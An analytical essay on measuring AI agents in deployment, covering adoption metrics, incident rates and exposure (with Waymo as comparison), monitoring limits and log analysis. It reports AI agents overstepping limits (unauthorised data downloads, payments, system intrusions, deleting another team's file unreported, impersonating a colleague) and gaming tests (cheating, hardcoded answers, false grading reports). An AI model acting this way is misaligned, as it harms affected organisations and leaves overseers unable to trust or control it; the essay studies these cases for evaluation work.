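Anthropic has no reliable way to group the requests in its API data into sessions. An agent may make 40 tool calls to fix one bug, and Anthropic can't reliably link them. Its February study therefore examined 998,481 calls separately. Claude judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% involved a person in some way. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible actions.

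These are percentages of calls, not of agents. Suppose one supervised coding agent makes 900 calls and ten unsupervised agents make ten calls each. Then 90% of calls have supervision, but only one agent in eleven does. The figures may also be too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But the figures may also understate supervision, because a customer's staff may review the final result in a system that Anthropic can't observe.

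The companies that publish these records also sell the agents. The Next Web pointed out that every number in the Codex study comes from OpenAI. Four of the study's six authors work there, and the other two were paid contractors. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and both companies published details that weaken their own headline claims, such as Anthropic's decline in turn length after January. But a seller chooses which questions to ask and when to publish, and it benefits from growth in use whether or not the agents do good work. Anthropic's pilot gave three outside groups more control over the questions and let them publish unwelcome findings, though Claude still classified the conversations.

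### AgentPulse's correlation of 0.05

Adoption can itself be an outcome. If people free to choose any agent keep returning to one, it presumably does something for them that a benchmark may have missed. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, tried to measure this from public data for 50 agents. They report a correlation of 0.05 between benchmark performance and adoption, and conclude that an agent's ability to complete tasks does not predict how widely people adopt it.

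The figure is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they have no consistent relationship. The benchmark ranking uses each agent's average published score on up to five tests, including SWE-bench Verified and GAIA. The adoption ranking uses this formula, with each count on a logarithmic scale:

adoption = 0.40 × GitHub stars + 0.35 × package downloads + 0.25 × installations in the code editor VS Code

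Many agents lack some of this information. Gao and colleagues gave every agent without a published benchmark score a neutral 0.5, and gave closed products zero for any public signal they lacked. OpenAI's Codex received an adoption score of zero, although OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users. Gao and colleagues also describe Codex as having no public repository, but Epoch AI took its 7,524 merged changes from a public Codex repository.

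Such zeros can reverse a real relationship. In this invented example, people prefer the agents with better scores, but the two best are closed products:

| Agent | Benchmark score | Real users | Recorded adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 80 | 5,000,000 | 0 |
| B (closed) | 70 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| D | 50 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| E | 40 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Benchmark scores have a correlation of 1 with real users, but −0.56 with recorded adoption. LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, both have a neutral benchmark score of 0.5, presumably by default. They may differ in popularity, but their measured ability is the same, which tends to push the correlation towards zero.

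An appendix to the paper reports a better test, in which benchmark scores and GitHub stars have a correlation of 0.40 among the 35 agents with public repositories, by the paper's count. With so few agents, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.1 and 0.65, and the neutral scores are still in the data. But the result suggests a moderate relationship, whereas the headline figure suggests none. Gao and colleagues base their own argument on these 35 agents. When they combined benchmark scores with the tone of online comments, the correlation with stars rose to 0.52.

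Stars are also a poor measure of continuing use. A developer can star a project after reading about it and never install it, and few people remove a star when they stop using a project. An agent could therefore keep nearly all its stars after its users have abandoned it.

### Measuring whether people keep using an agent

Young writes in *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) that an agent can "pass every benchmark and be abandoned by its intended users". The benchmark cannot detect this, and logs of the agent's activity would show that use fell but not why.

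Young proposes starting with a roster of everyone who has access, because people who never open the agent don't appear in its logs. Suppose a hospital gives an agent to 200 clerks, 50 of them try it, and 45 still use it every week three months later. Those 45 are 90% of the clerks who tried the agent but only 22.5% of those who were given access.

The software then places each person on the roster in one of five stages:

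| Stage | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Notice | Has access but has not used the agent |
| Attempt | Has used it at least once |
| Navigate | Has used it in at least three different weeks |
| Transform | Has used it in at least six weeks, with 60% of sessions running to 12 or more turns and at least 55% of tasks successful |
| Embed | Meets the Transform test and has used it in at least 90% of weeks since first use |

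The later stages separate regular use from use that has changed someone's work. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts people as active users if they have taken at least one intentional action in 28 days. This count doesn't distinguish an employee who asks for one synonym in that time from one who has moved half the job to the assistant.

Young tested the stages on simulated groups of 167 users over 149 days. In both a "healthy" group and a "shallow" one, at least 98% became regular users, so a count of active users would hardly distinguish the groups. The program placed 25.1% of the healthy group in the last two stages and nobody from the shallow group. It also identified four other simulated patterns, including one in which a few enthusiasts did most of the work. However, Young designed the groups and the thresholds together and says the test can't show whether the thresholds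 fit real employees. The suggested remedies, such as improving access, rather than adding training, for people who never start, are also untested.

At least one of Young's thresholds, the test of 12 turns, looks doubtful for coding agents. In Anthropic's June study, a typical Claude Code session had about four turns, and each user instruction set off around ten actions. If a turn means one exchange with the user, most sessions would fail the test, even when the agent did hours of work. A better agent might need even fewer instructions, which would make its users look less committed.

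High use doesn't prove that people find an agent valuable. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff moved most of their AI use to Codex within about a month, during the company's push to adopt it. They may well have found Codex better than ChatGPT, but the records can't show whether they switched for that reason or because their employer encouraged it.

Falling use is just as ambiguous, and Young treats this as a limit of the whole method. Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a sales report every Monday, then sets it to run on a schedule. The number of sessions the analyst starts falls from four a month to none, as it would if the analyst had given up on the agent. Recording scheduled runs as well as human requests could distinguish the two cases, but the logs would still need to include whether anyone opened the report.

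## Counting incidents with and without a measure of exposure

The rate at which an agent does harm is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, a measure of how much chance there was for something to go wrong. Records of who uses the agent, and how often, are not enough to calculate it. Waymo publishes such a rate for its driverless taxis, as injury crashes per million miles. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published descriptions of 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, without any measure of how much work the agents had done.

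### How Waymo calculates its crash rate

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77:

reduction = 1 − (0.67 / 3.77) = 82%

In counts, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

The two sources of data define a crash differently. Waymo must tell the US road safety regulator about any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury or damage. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human crash data come mostly from police reports, which leave out many such bumps. Waymo therefore bases its main comparison on more serious crashes:

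| Severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, against an expected 58. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference.

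People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to the regulator, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. If it divides the reported rate by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so the correction can't account for most of the difference.

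Another choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile for human drivers. Using crashes per mile instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe, because police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average.

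Finally, to compare driving on similar roads, Waymo uses human crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, for an average of four. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the human rate to compare against is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in this way because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

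The comparison covers everyone who drives in those places, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Vehicle age explains little of the difference. In an insurance-claims study that Waymo cites, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models driven by humans.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo had fewer crashes overall. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, the study found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, while Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both Austin results can be correct, because they cover different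 years and different kinds of crash.

### What the average hides

The 82% depends heavily on the San Francisco Bay Area, which accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but, by the published rates, 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had. Waymo's reduction there is 90%, compared with 65% in Los Angeles. Without the Bay Area, the overall figure would be about 73%. The 82% also combines all the software versions Waymo has used since it began driving without people at the wheel, so a recent decline in safety could be hard to see.

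The crash rate doesn't show who caused the crashes either. The newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes when the company had driven 96 million miles. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel that came off, a mechanical failure rather than a driving error.

The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Fortune reported in November 2026 that several Waymo cars had entered a freeway construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

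These events would not have changed the number of injury crashes even if the comparison had included freeways and run until November. Dividing the number of closures the cars wrongly entered by the number they encountered could reveal the problem. Five wrong entries would be alarming out of 20 closures, but much less so out of 20,000. Pausing driverless freeway rides also removes passengers' exposure to freeway incidents, so a count of zero in the following month is no evidence that Waymo has fixed anything.

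### Why OpenAI's 19 incidents are not a rate

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI cases in which one model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission and another made an unauthorised payment with someone else's cryptocurrency. In a third case, a model whose job was to grade other models tried to submit false reports. The 19 incidents happened between January and October 6, 2026, most of them in May or June.

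Like the failures in the 115-day study, these cases show what can go wrong. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs the 19 cases came from, how many actions the agents took, or how many of them had permission to do anything harmful. Here are two invented possibilities:

| Runs | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 19 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 19,000,000 | 19 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Chance adds much less uncertainty than not knowing the exposure. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, a count of 19 is compatible with an expected number between about 11 and 30. That is less than a threefold range, while the two invented exposures differ by a factor of 1,000.

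The count of 19 is also incomplete. In mid-October, OpenAI added four cases from June, three of which it had learned about only in August or September. It has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. That should uncover more incidents even if the agents behave as before, so a higher count next year could reflect better monitoring.

OpenAI also decides what to publish. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (OpenAI, September 2026) sets out a voluntary system, whereas Waymo must by law report its crashes. By September 26, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One incident can affect several organisations, so this doesn't prove that 80 or more cases are missing. But Axios reported the same day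 that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, so the 19 published cases are probably a small selection.

Some incidents became public late or through outsiders. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear about it until September. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. One could count those posts as a single incident or as 17,000.

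OpenAI may have a usable denominator for part of its work. The newsletter AI News reports that the company monitors tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. But at least some of the 19 published cases came from tests of new models, so dividing 19 by the number of coding runs would mix two kinds of work.

Anthropic has published more of the data needed to calculate an incident rate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about two incidents per 100,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts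 of many kinds without finding another case as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first figure. The lower rate does not reflect safer behavior by Claude. Anthropic's first scan flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts (1.9%) for possible signs of internet access, and in most of the others Claude probably had no chance to enter anyone's system. The count of 141,000 is therefore a better measure of exposure for this kind of incident, even though it was incomplete.

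### What no incidents in 3,000 runs can establish

A company that has seen no incidents can't conclude that the rate is zero. If every run has the same probability p of an incident, and the runs are independent, the chance of getting through n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 3,000 runs:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

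An agent that causes an incident in one of every 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without one. A company that then used the agent for a million runs a year could expect about 1,000 incidents annually. The approximation 3/n works for any large number of runs, so lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without an incident.

Incidents among agents that work together may not be independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Suppose the 3,000 clean runs came from 30 groups of 100 agents that could read each other's work. If one incident tends to set off others in the same group, it is safer to treat the record as 30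 observations. The bound is then about 9.5% of groups, and a single affected group could produce dozens of incidents.

The calculation also assumes that monitoring would catch every incident. If it catches only half, 3,000 runs with no detected incidents give the same bound as 1,500 with perfect detection, so the bound doubles to 0.2%. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, warns that the monitor can miss problems and can flag legitimate activity.

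Outsiders usually know little about how much a company's monitoring misses. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

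METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal report, including examples that the company withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version would therefore have put too much trust in any record showing no incidents if it was based on that monitoring. The review had limits, since METR worked from the report alone and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

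### Choosing an exposure for agents

Miles suit cars fairly well because most driving involves some risk of a crash. Agents have no such obvious unit, and the choice can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, two versions of an agent each cause four incidents. An external action is one that affects something outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending an email:

| Exposure | Old version | New version | Incidents per 1,000, old | Incidents per 1,000, new |
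|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Hours | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 1 |
| External actions | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Actions that nobody can undo | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The new version gets longer tasks and does more in each run. It has five times as many incidents per run as the old version, but half as many per hour and a quarter as many per external action. The two versions have the same number of incidents per irreversible action.

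Runs are the easiest to count, but one run may last a few seconds and another a whole working day. Counting hours accounts for that difference, but an agent can spend much of its time waiting for automatic checks to finish. External actions seem the best general choice for measuring harm to other people, because an agent that only reads files and writes drafts can't do outsiders much harm. But the number of actions depends on the software. If an update makes the agent send ten emails one at a time instead of in a single batch, the count rises tenfold while the risk stays about the same.

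Irreversible actions are the best measure of exposure to the worst outcomes, since a user can discard a bad draft but may never recover a payment or a deleted backup. Only about 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study appeared to be irreversible. An agent that has taken 100 such actions without an incident could still have a true rate of nearly 3% per irreversible action, even if it has completed thousands of harmless runs.

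It is therefore better to choose a measure of exposure for each type of incident than to use one for all of them. For unauthorised payments, the denominator could be attempted payments, and for deleted data, it could be the deletions the agent attempted where it had permission to delete. If the denominator were all runs instead, a company could lower its reported rate of deleted data without making any data safer, by adding thousands of runs by agents with no permission to delete.

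Incidents also need severity ratings, which the 889 governance events in the 115-day study lacked. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, each labelled by a language model. It rates 40.7% as negligible and 3.4% as severe, so the total gives little idea of the harm. The complaints are unverified and have no measure of exposure either, so a rise could come from worse agents, more users or a greater willingness to complain.

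Some events should be recorded even though nobody was hurt. In their work on AI incident reporting, Wei and Heim define incidents to include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. By that definition, the Waymo cars in the construction closure belong in a count of incidents but not in an injury rate.

### Scenario tests and their denominators

Researchers know the exact denominator in a test because they decide how many runs to make. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large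 file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

These rates allow a fair comparison between models, which OpenAI's list of incidents does not. They don't predict how often an agent will cheat at work, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and each counts equally in the average. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, for an average of 0.8%. If half of a company's tasks resemble that scenario, the agent could cheat in 10% of them. If none do, it might never cheat.

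There are also too few repeats to learn much about any single situation. According to Faisal, Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. With no cheating in five runs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate for that variant is 45%. The average over all scenarios is much more precise, but a company with one particular use in mind can't rely on it.

Even with an exact count of runs, the choice of denominator can change a result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that under ordinary instructions, models cheated in 37.1% of the runs that passed a cybersecurity test. Their average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without cheating, so 15.4% of all runs passed by cheating. Both figures are correct, but 37.1% is the right one for deciding how far to trust a pass. Kouremetis compares the result with an earlier audit that found cheating in 0.3% of logs. That audit divided by all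 logs, so the more comparable figure is 15.4%, which is still about 50 times as high.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for robots that covers supervision more directly. Its seven measures include how often a robot uses an ability it has no permission to use, how quickly a person can take control, whether the robot still follows its rules after a software update, and whether its records show who authorised what. A robot that opens a restricted door to deliver a parcel would succeed on an ordinary benchmark but fail the first measure. A driverless car that enters a closed road without hitting anything is a similar case.

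EmbodiedGovBench has the same weakness as Gray Swan's test, because its designers decide how often a robot encounters a restricted door. The link between its scores and what happens in deployment is also unproven. To test that link, someone would have to follow robots with high and low scores through similar work and compare their incidents per restricted door encountered, or per attempt by a person to take control.

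## Logs, versions and the ability to re-run an agent's work

People who investigate an incident, or check whether an update made an agent safer, depend on records saved at the time. Which records they need depends on what they want to repeat. Suppose an agent spends a week on an experiment and writes a paper about it. Another laboratory might want to repeat the evaluation by giving other agents the same test under the same conditions. A reviewer might want to reconstruct the run to find out how the agent arrived at one number in its paper. A scientist might want to reproduce the work by carrying out the experiment again to see whether the result holds.

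An agent's work can be logged, reproducible or correct without being the other two. A complete log may document an experiment that nobody else can reproduce, and an agent that kept no log may still produce a correct result.

### Repeating an evaluation

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tries to make agent evaluations repeatable. It reports 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, or under $2 per run. Common test software started the agents, recorded every call to a model and added up the costs. The models shared harnesses so that differences in score would come from the models. Before this, researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

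The harness can greatly affect results. On one web-browsing benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in another cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness built for coding beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The team then used a language model to search the logs for certain kinds of behaviour, and people checked a sample of what it flagged. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents had found the official answers online. On other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. In simulated flight bookings, some paid with the wrong credit card.

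The tests also had problems. One harness that came with τ-bench, a customer service simulation, included test questions among its worked examples. The team discarded those results after paying for the runs. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those failures may therefore be weak evidence about the models. Repeating the evaluation with the same software would have repeated these faults.

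### Succeeding every time

Even a well-controlled evaluation can give a different result the next day. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%. Researchers use pass^k for the chance that all of k attempts succeed and pass@k for the chance that at least one does:

| Attempts (k) | All succeed (pass^k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) |
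|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 43% | over 99.9% |

A high pass@k helps a programmer who can test several patches and keep the best one, but a company whose agent issues refunds without supervision needs a high pass^k.

The 43% figure assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Its average would also be 90%, but it would complete 90% of the tasks eight times in a row, and its users could learn which tasks not to give it.

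Agents differ in how consistently they repeat a success. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gave three models 89 tasks about building sensors and ran each task three times. An Opus model passed 238 of its 267 trials and a GPT model passed 229, but GPT passed all three trials on 76 tasks and Opus on only 67. Nearly all of GPT's failures came from ten tasks that it failed almost every time. If its failures had fallen at random, it would have passed all three trials on about 56 tasks. A few trials ended without a verified score, but too few to change the order of the two models.

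Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and part of τ-bench. They ran each task five times and calculated the consistency of the outcomes from p, the share of successful runs:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

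Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which covers an agent's consistency, its tolerance of faults and rewording, and how well it judges its own chances of success. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task. These results suggest that a buyer shouldn't infer consistency from rising average accuracy. They don't establish how consistent the best agents of late 2026 are, because Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and stronger models have appeared since.

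### The argument for reading logs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score alone can't support a decision to deploy an agent. Anyone who relies on the score assumes that it reflects ability, that the ability will be useful in real work, and that the agent will use it safely. Each assumption can be false without changing the score. For example, an agent that copies a fix from a project's history gets the same score as one that works out the fix itself.

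Their main example is the airline version of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: the official answer conflicted with the policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or grading had errors in eight. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Both 20.8% of 50 tasks and 40% of 25 tasks come to about 10 tasks, so the models had almost never completed a faulty task five times in a row. The search for faults began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises a score even if some are hard rather than faulty. But the researchers checked each one by hand, and they later learned that an earlier audit had found many of the same faults.

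They also examined 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline would want to know this before letting either model handle refunds.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to reading logs. The first is that one could fix the benchmarks instead, but designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The second is that only results matter, but a test is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a lucky shortcut may not work there. The third is that the logs are too long for people to read, so another fallible model has to read them. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and that people can check a sample of the model's labels.

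The argument is convincing for cheating, faulty tests and dangerous actions. It is weaker for results that appear later, because an agent's log ends before a maintainer rejects the patch or a customer complains. The amount of checking should depend on the purpose. Someone looking for deleted databases should worry about missed cases, since false alarms are easy to dismiss, but someone estimating whether a habit makes agents succeed more often has to control both kinds of error. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes defining the purpose the first step.

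A failed run can also do damage that the score leaves out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The benchmark result is a failed task, but the log also records the renaming of an account in a shared system, which nobody reversed.

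Wang and colleagues had a language model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Both findings depend on the model's judgement. A simple text search gave firmer evidence that in 26 of 58 failures from one collection, a provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. The people who labelled these failures mostly blamed other agents in the team. To prevent such mislabelling, the log has to include the harness's own errors and actions as well as the agents' messages.

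### Following a run of 13 million tokens

Few people can read a log that runs to hundreds of pages. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) use the term "observability envelope" for what evaluators can reliably learn about an agent from a test, and argue that it is shrinking as runs get longer and involve more agents. Their program, released by the UK AI Security Institute, places a run's events on one timeline. It takes facts such as token counts and human messages straight from the log, and uses a language model to label what the agent was doing at each point. Every label links back to the original text.

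They tried it on a run from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper. The paper's original authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers the agents wrote.

The run examined with Transect used Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw, the program used in the 115-day study. The main agent started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the 13 million tokens, so someone who read only the main conversation would miss most of the work. The log also contains 57 messages from a human operator, many of them about permissions and access. A person had to help the agents get started, though they may have done the engineering alone.

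The labelling model classified only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Reviewing and writing the manuscript took roughly three-quarters of the new tokens. These figures fit the original evaluators' view that the agents produced thorough negative findings rather than new ideas. But each output could have only one label, so an idea that came up during debugging would count as debugging. The labelling model, also Claude Opus 4.7, classified every output five times and gave 82% of them the same label all five times. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't show the labels are correct, and that only a comparison with human experts could test that.

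They also found 922 cases in which one agent opened a file that another had written. In 558 (61%), it was unclear why the agent opened the file. The researchers suggest that the harness should also record what each agent read, the versions of each file and what the sub-agents sent back. Without those records, it is hard to tell whether a sub-agent's criticism changed the paper or the main agent ignored it.

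### What to save and what a replay can do

Someone who wants to reconstruct a run needs more than the conversation:

| Record | Reason to save it |
|---|---|
| Model, exact version and provider | The model behind a name can change |
| Harness version and settings | An update can change the tools, limits or handling of memory |
| All prompts, including hidden ones | Instructions from different sources can conflict |
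| Memory at the start of the run | The agent may act on notes from earlier work |
| Full tool responses | Web pages and databases change |
| Permissions and human approvals | They determine whether an action broke a rule |
| Random settings | They affect which words the model chooses |
| File versions and final output | Later edits can overwrite what the agent produced |

Conflicting prompts caused errors on AssistantBench. The benchmark's instructions were to return nothing if the agent couldn't find an answer, while the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation, which the scoring program counted as a wrong answer. Someone who had saved only the benchmark's prompt would probably have blamed the model for these errors.

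Saving everything is risky because logs can contain passwords, trade secrets and customers' messages. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing names and giving independent evaluators restricted access. Permanently deleting sensitive text may also remove what the agent was responding to, so it is safer to keep a protected original and share an edited copy.

A full record lets engineers replay a run by feeding the stored model outputs and tool responses through the harness in order. The replay shows what happened without calling the model. Finding out what the agent would have done with a different instruction requires calling the model again.

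Hosted models, which run on a provider's computers, make such a rerun difficult. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers replaced a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without changing its name or telling users. Services that pass requests on to several providers could also supply differently compressed copies of a model under one name. When OpenAI removed an option from two of its models, several harnesses stopped working. Users can also lose access to a model entirely, as users of Claude Fable 5 did for a time in June 2026. If a provider retires a model for good, researchers can only play back the recorded run.

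Even an unchanged model may give different outputs for the same input. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and the results still varied. Rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny numerical difference may change one word, which may change the agent's next action.

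Running a model on one's own computers keeps the version fixed, but rounding can still differ between runs. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran three of its four models this way and still warns that a rerun won't produce the same transcript. It published the logs and outputs, so others can repeat the grading. After an incident, rerunning the situation many times and counting how often the problem returns is therefore more useful than expecting an exact copy.

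### Turning a building's records into tests

BTS-AgentBench shows how much a benchmark can replay if its designers plan for it. Kim and Lee used a program to turn several years of sensor readings from buildings into 532 episodes, each with questions, tools for looking up data, and correct answers that the program calculated from the readings.

One episode uses an air-pressure sensor that recorded 12.9457 at 7:03:23.64 a.m. on February 3, 2022. A simulated user asks for the reading without giving a time, so the agent has to ask for the time. The user then changes the request to the reading nearest 7:03. To finish, the agent must check whether that week's data are complete enough to rely on, and it must name the sensor it used.

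Kim and Lee distinguish three kinds of replay. The first selects the same episodes again from the source data, the second recalculates their correct answers, and the third rescores a stored transcript. None of them calls the agent's model, so a change at the provider can't affect them. The program rebuilt the published episodes byte for byte.

The models failed 216 of the scored runs, including runs on a second set of tasks about district heating. In 202 of these failures (93.5%), the linked records showed failed requirements that checking only the final answer would have missed. This high share is partly expected, because the final answer was correct in 123 of the 216 runs, so the failure had to lie elsewhere. It is more informative that 79 of the other 93 runs had both a wrong final answer and at least one other fault.

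Some of these faults matter in practice. In one kind of task, the agent must find the sensor with the highest reading in a month and then check the quality of that sensor's data. The agent checked the wrong sensor in 28 of 40 failed runs and in none of the 41 successful ones. A building manager could easily overlook this error in a plausible report, because final answers rarely include the sensor's identifier.

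Other failures may be technicalities. Two reviewers read 31 of the failed runs without seeing the program's verdicts, and both considered the selected answers acceptable in 30. The reviewers applied different standards, and neither fully checked the benchmark's rules the way the program did. All 202 cases failed under strict rules, but an unknown number would not have bothered a user.

A benchmark made from records uses data from real buildings, and anyone can check the answers. A facility can also build its own version without sending its records elsewhere. Like other benchmarks, it lets people compare models safely.

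The conversion also removes much of the records' realism. The questions come from templates that the program filled in, not from building managers. The program dropped ties, sensors with too little data and cases without a unique answer, although a real employee would have to deal with them. The agent also can't change anything in the building, such as a valve setting or a room's temperature.

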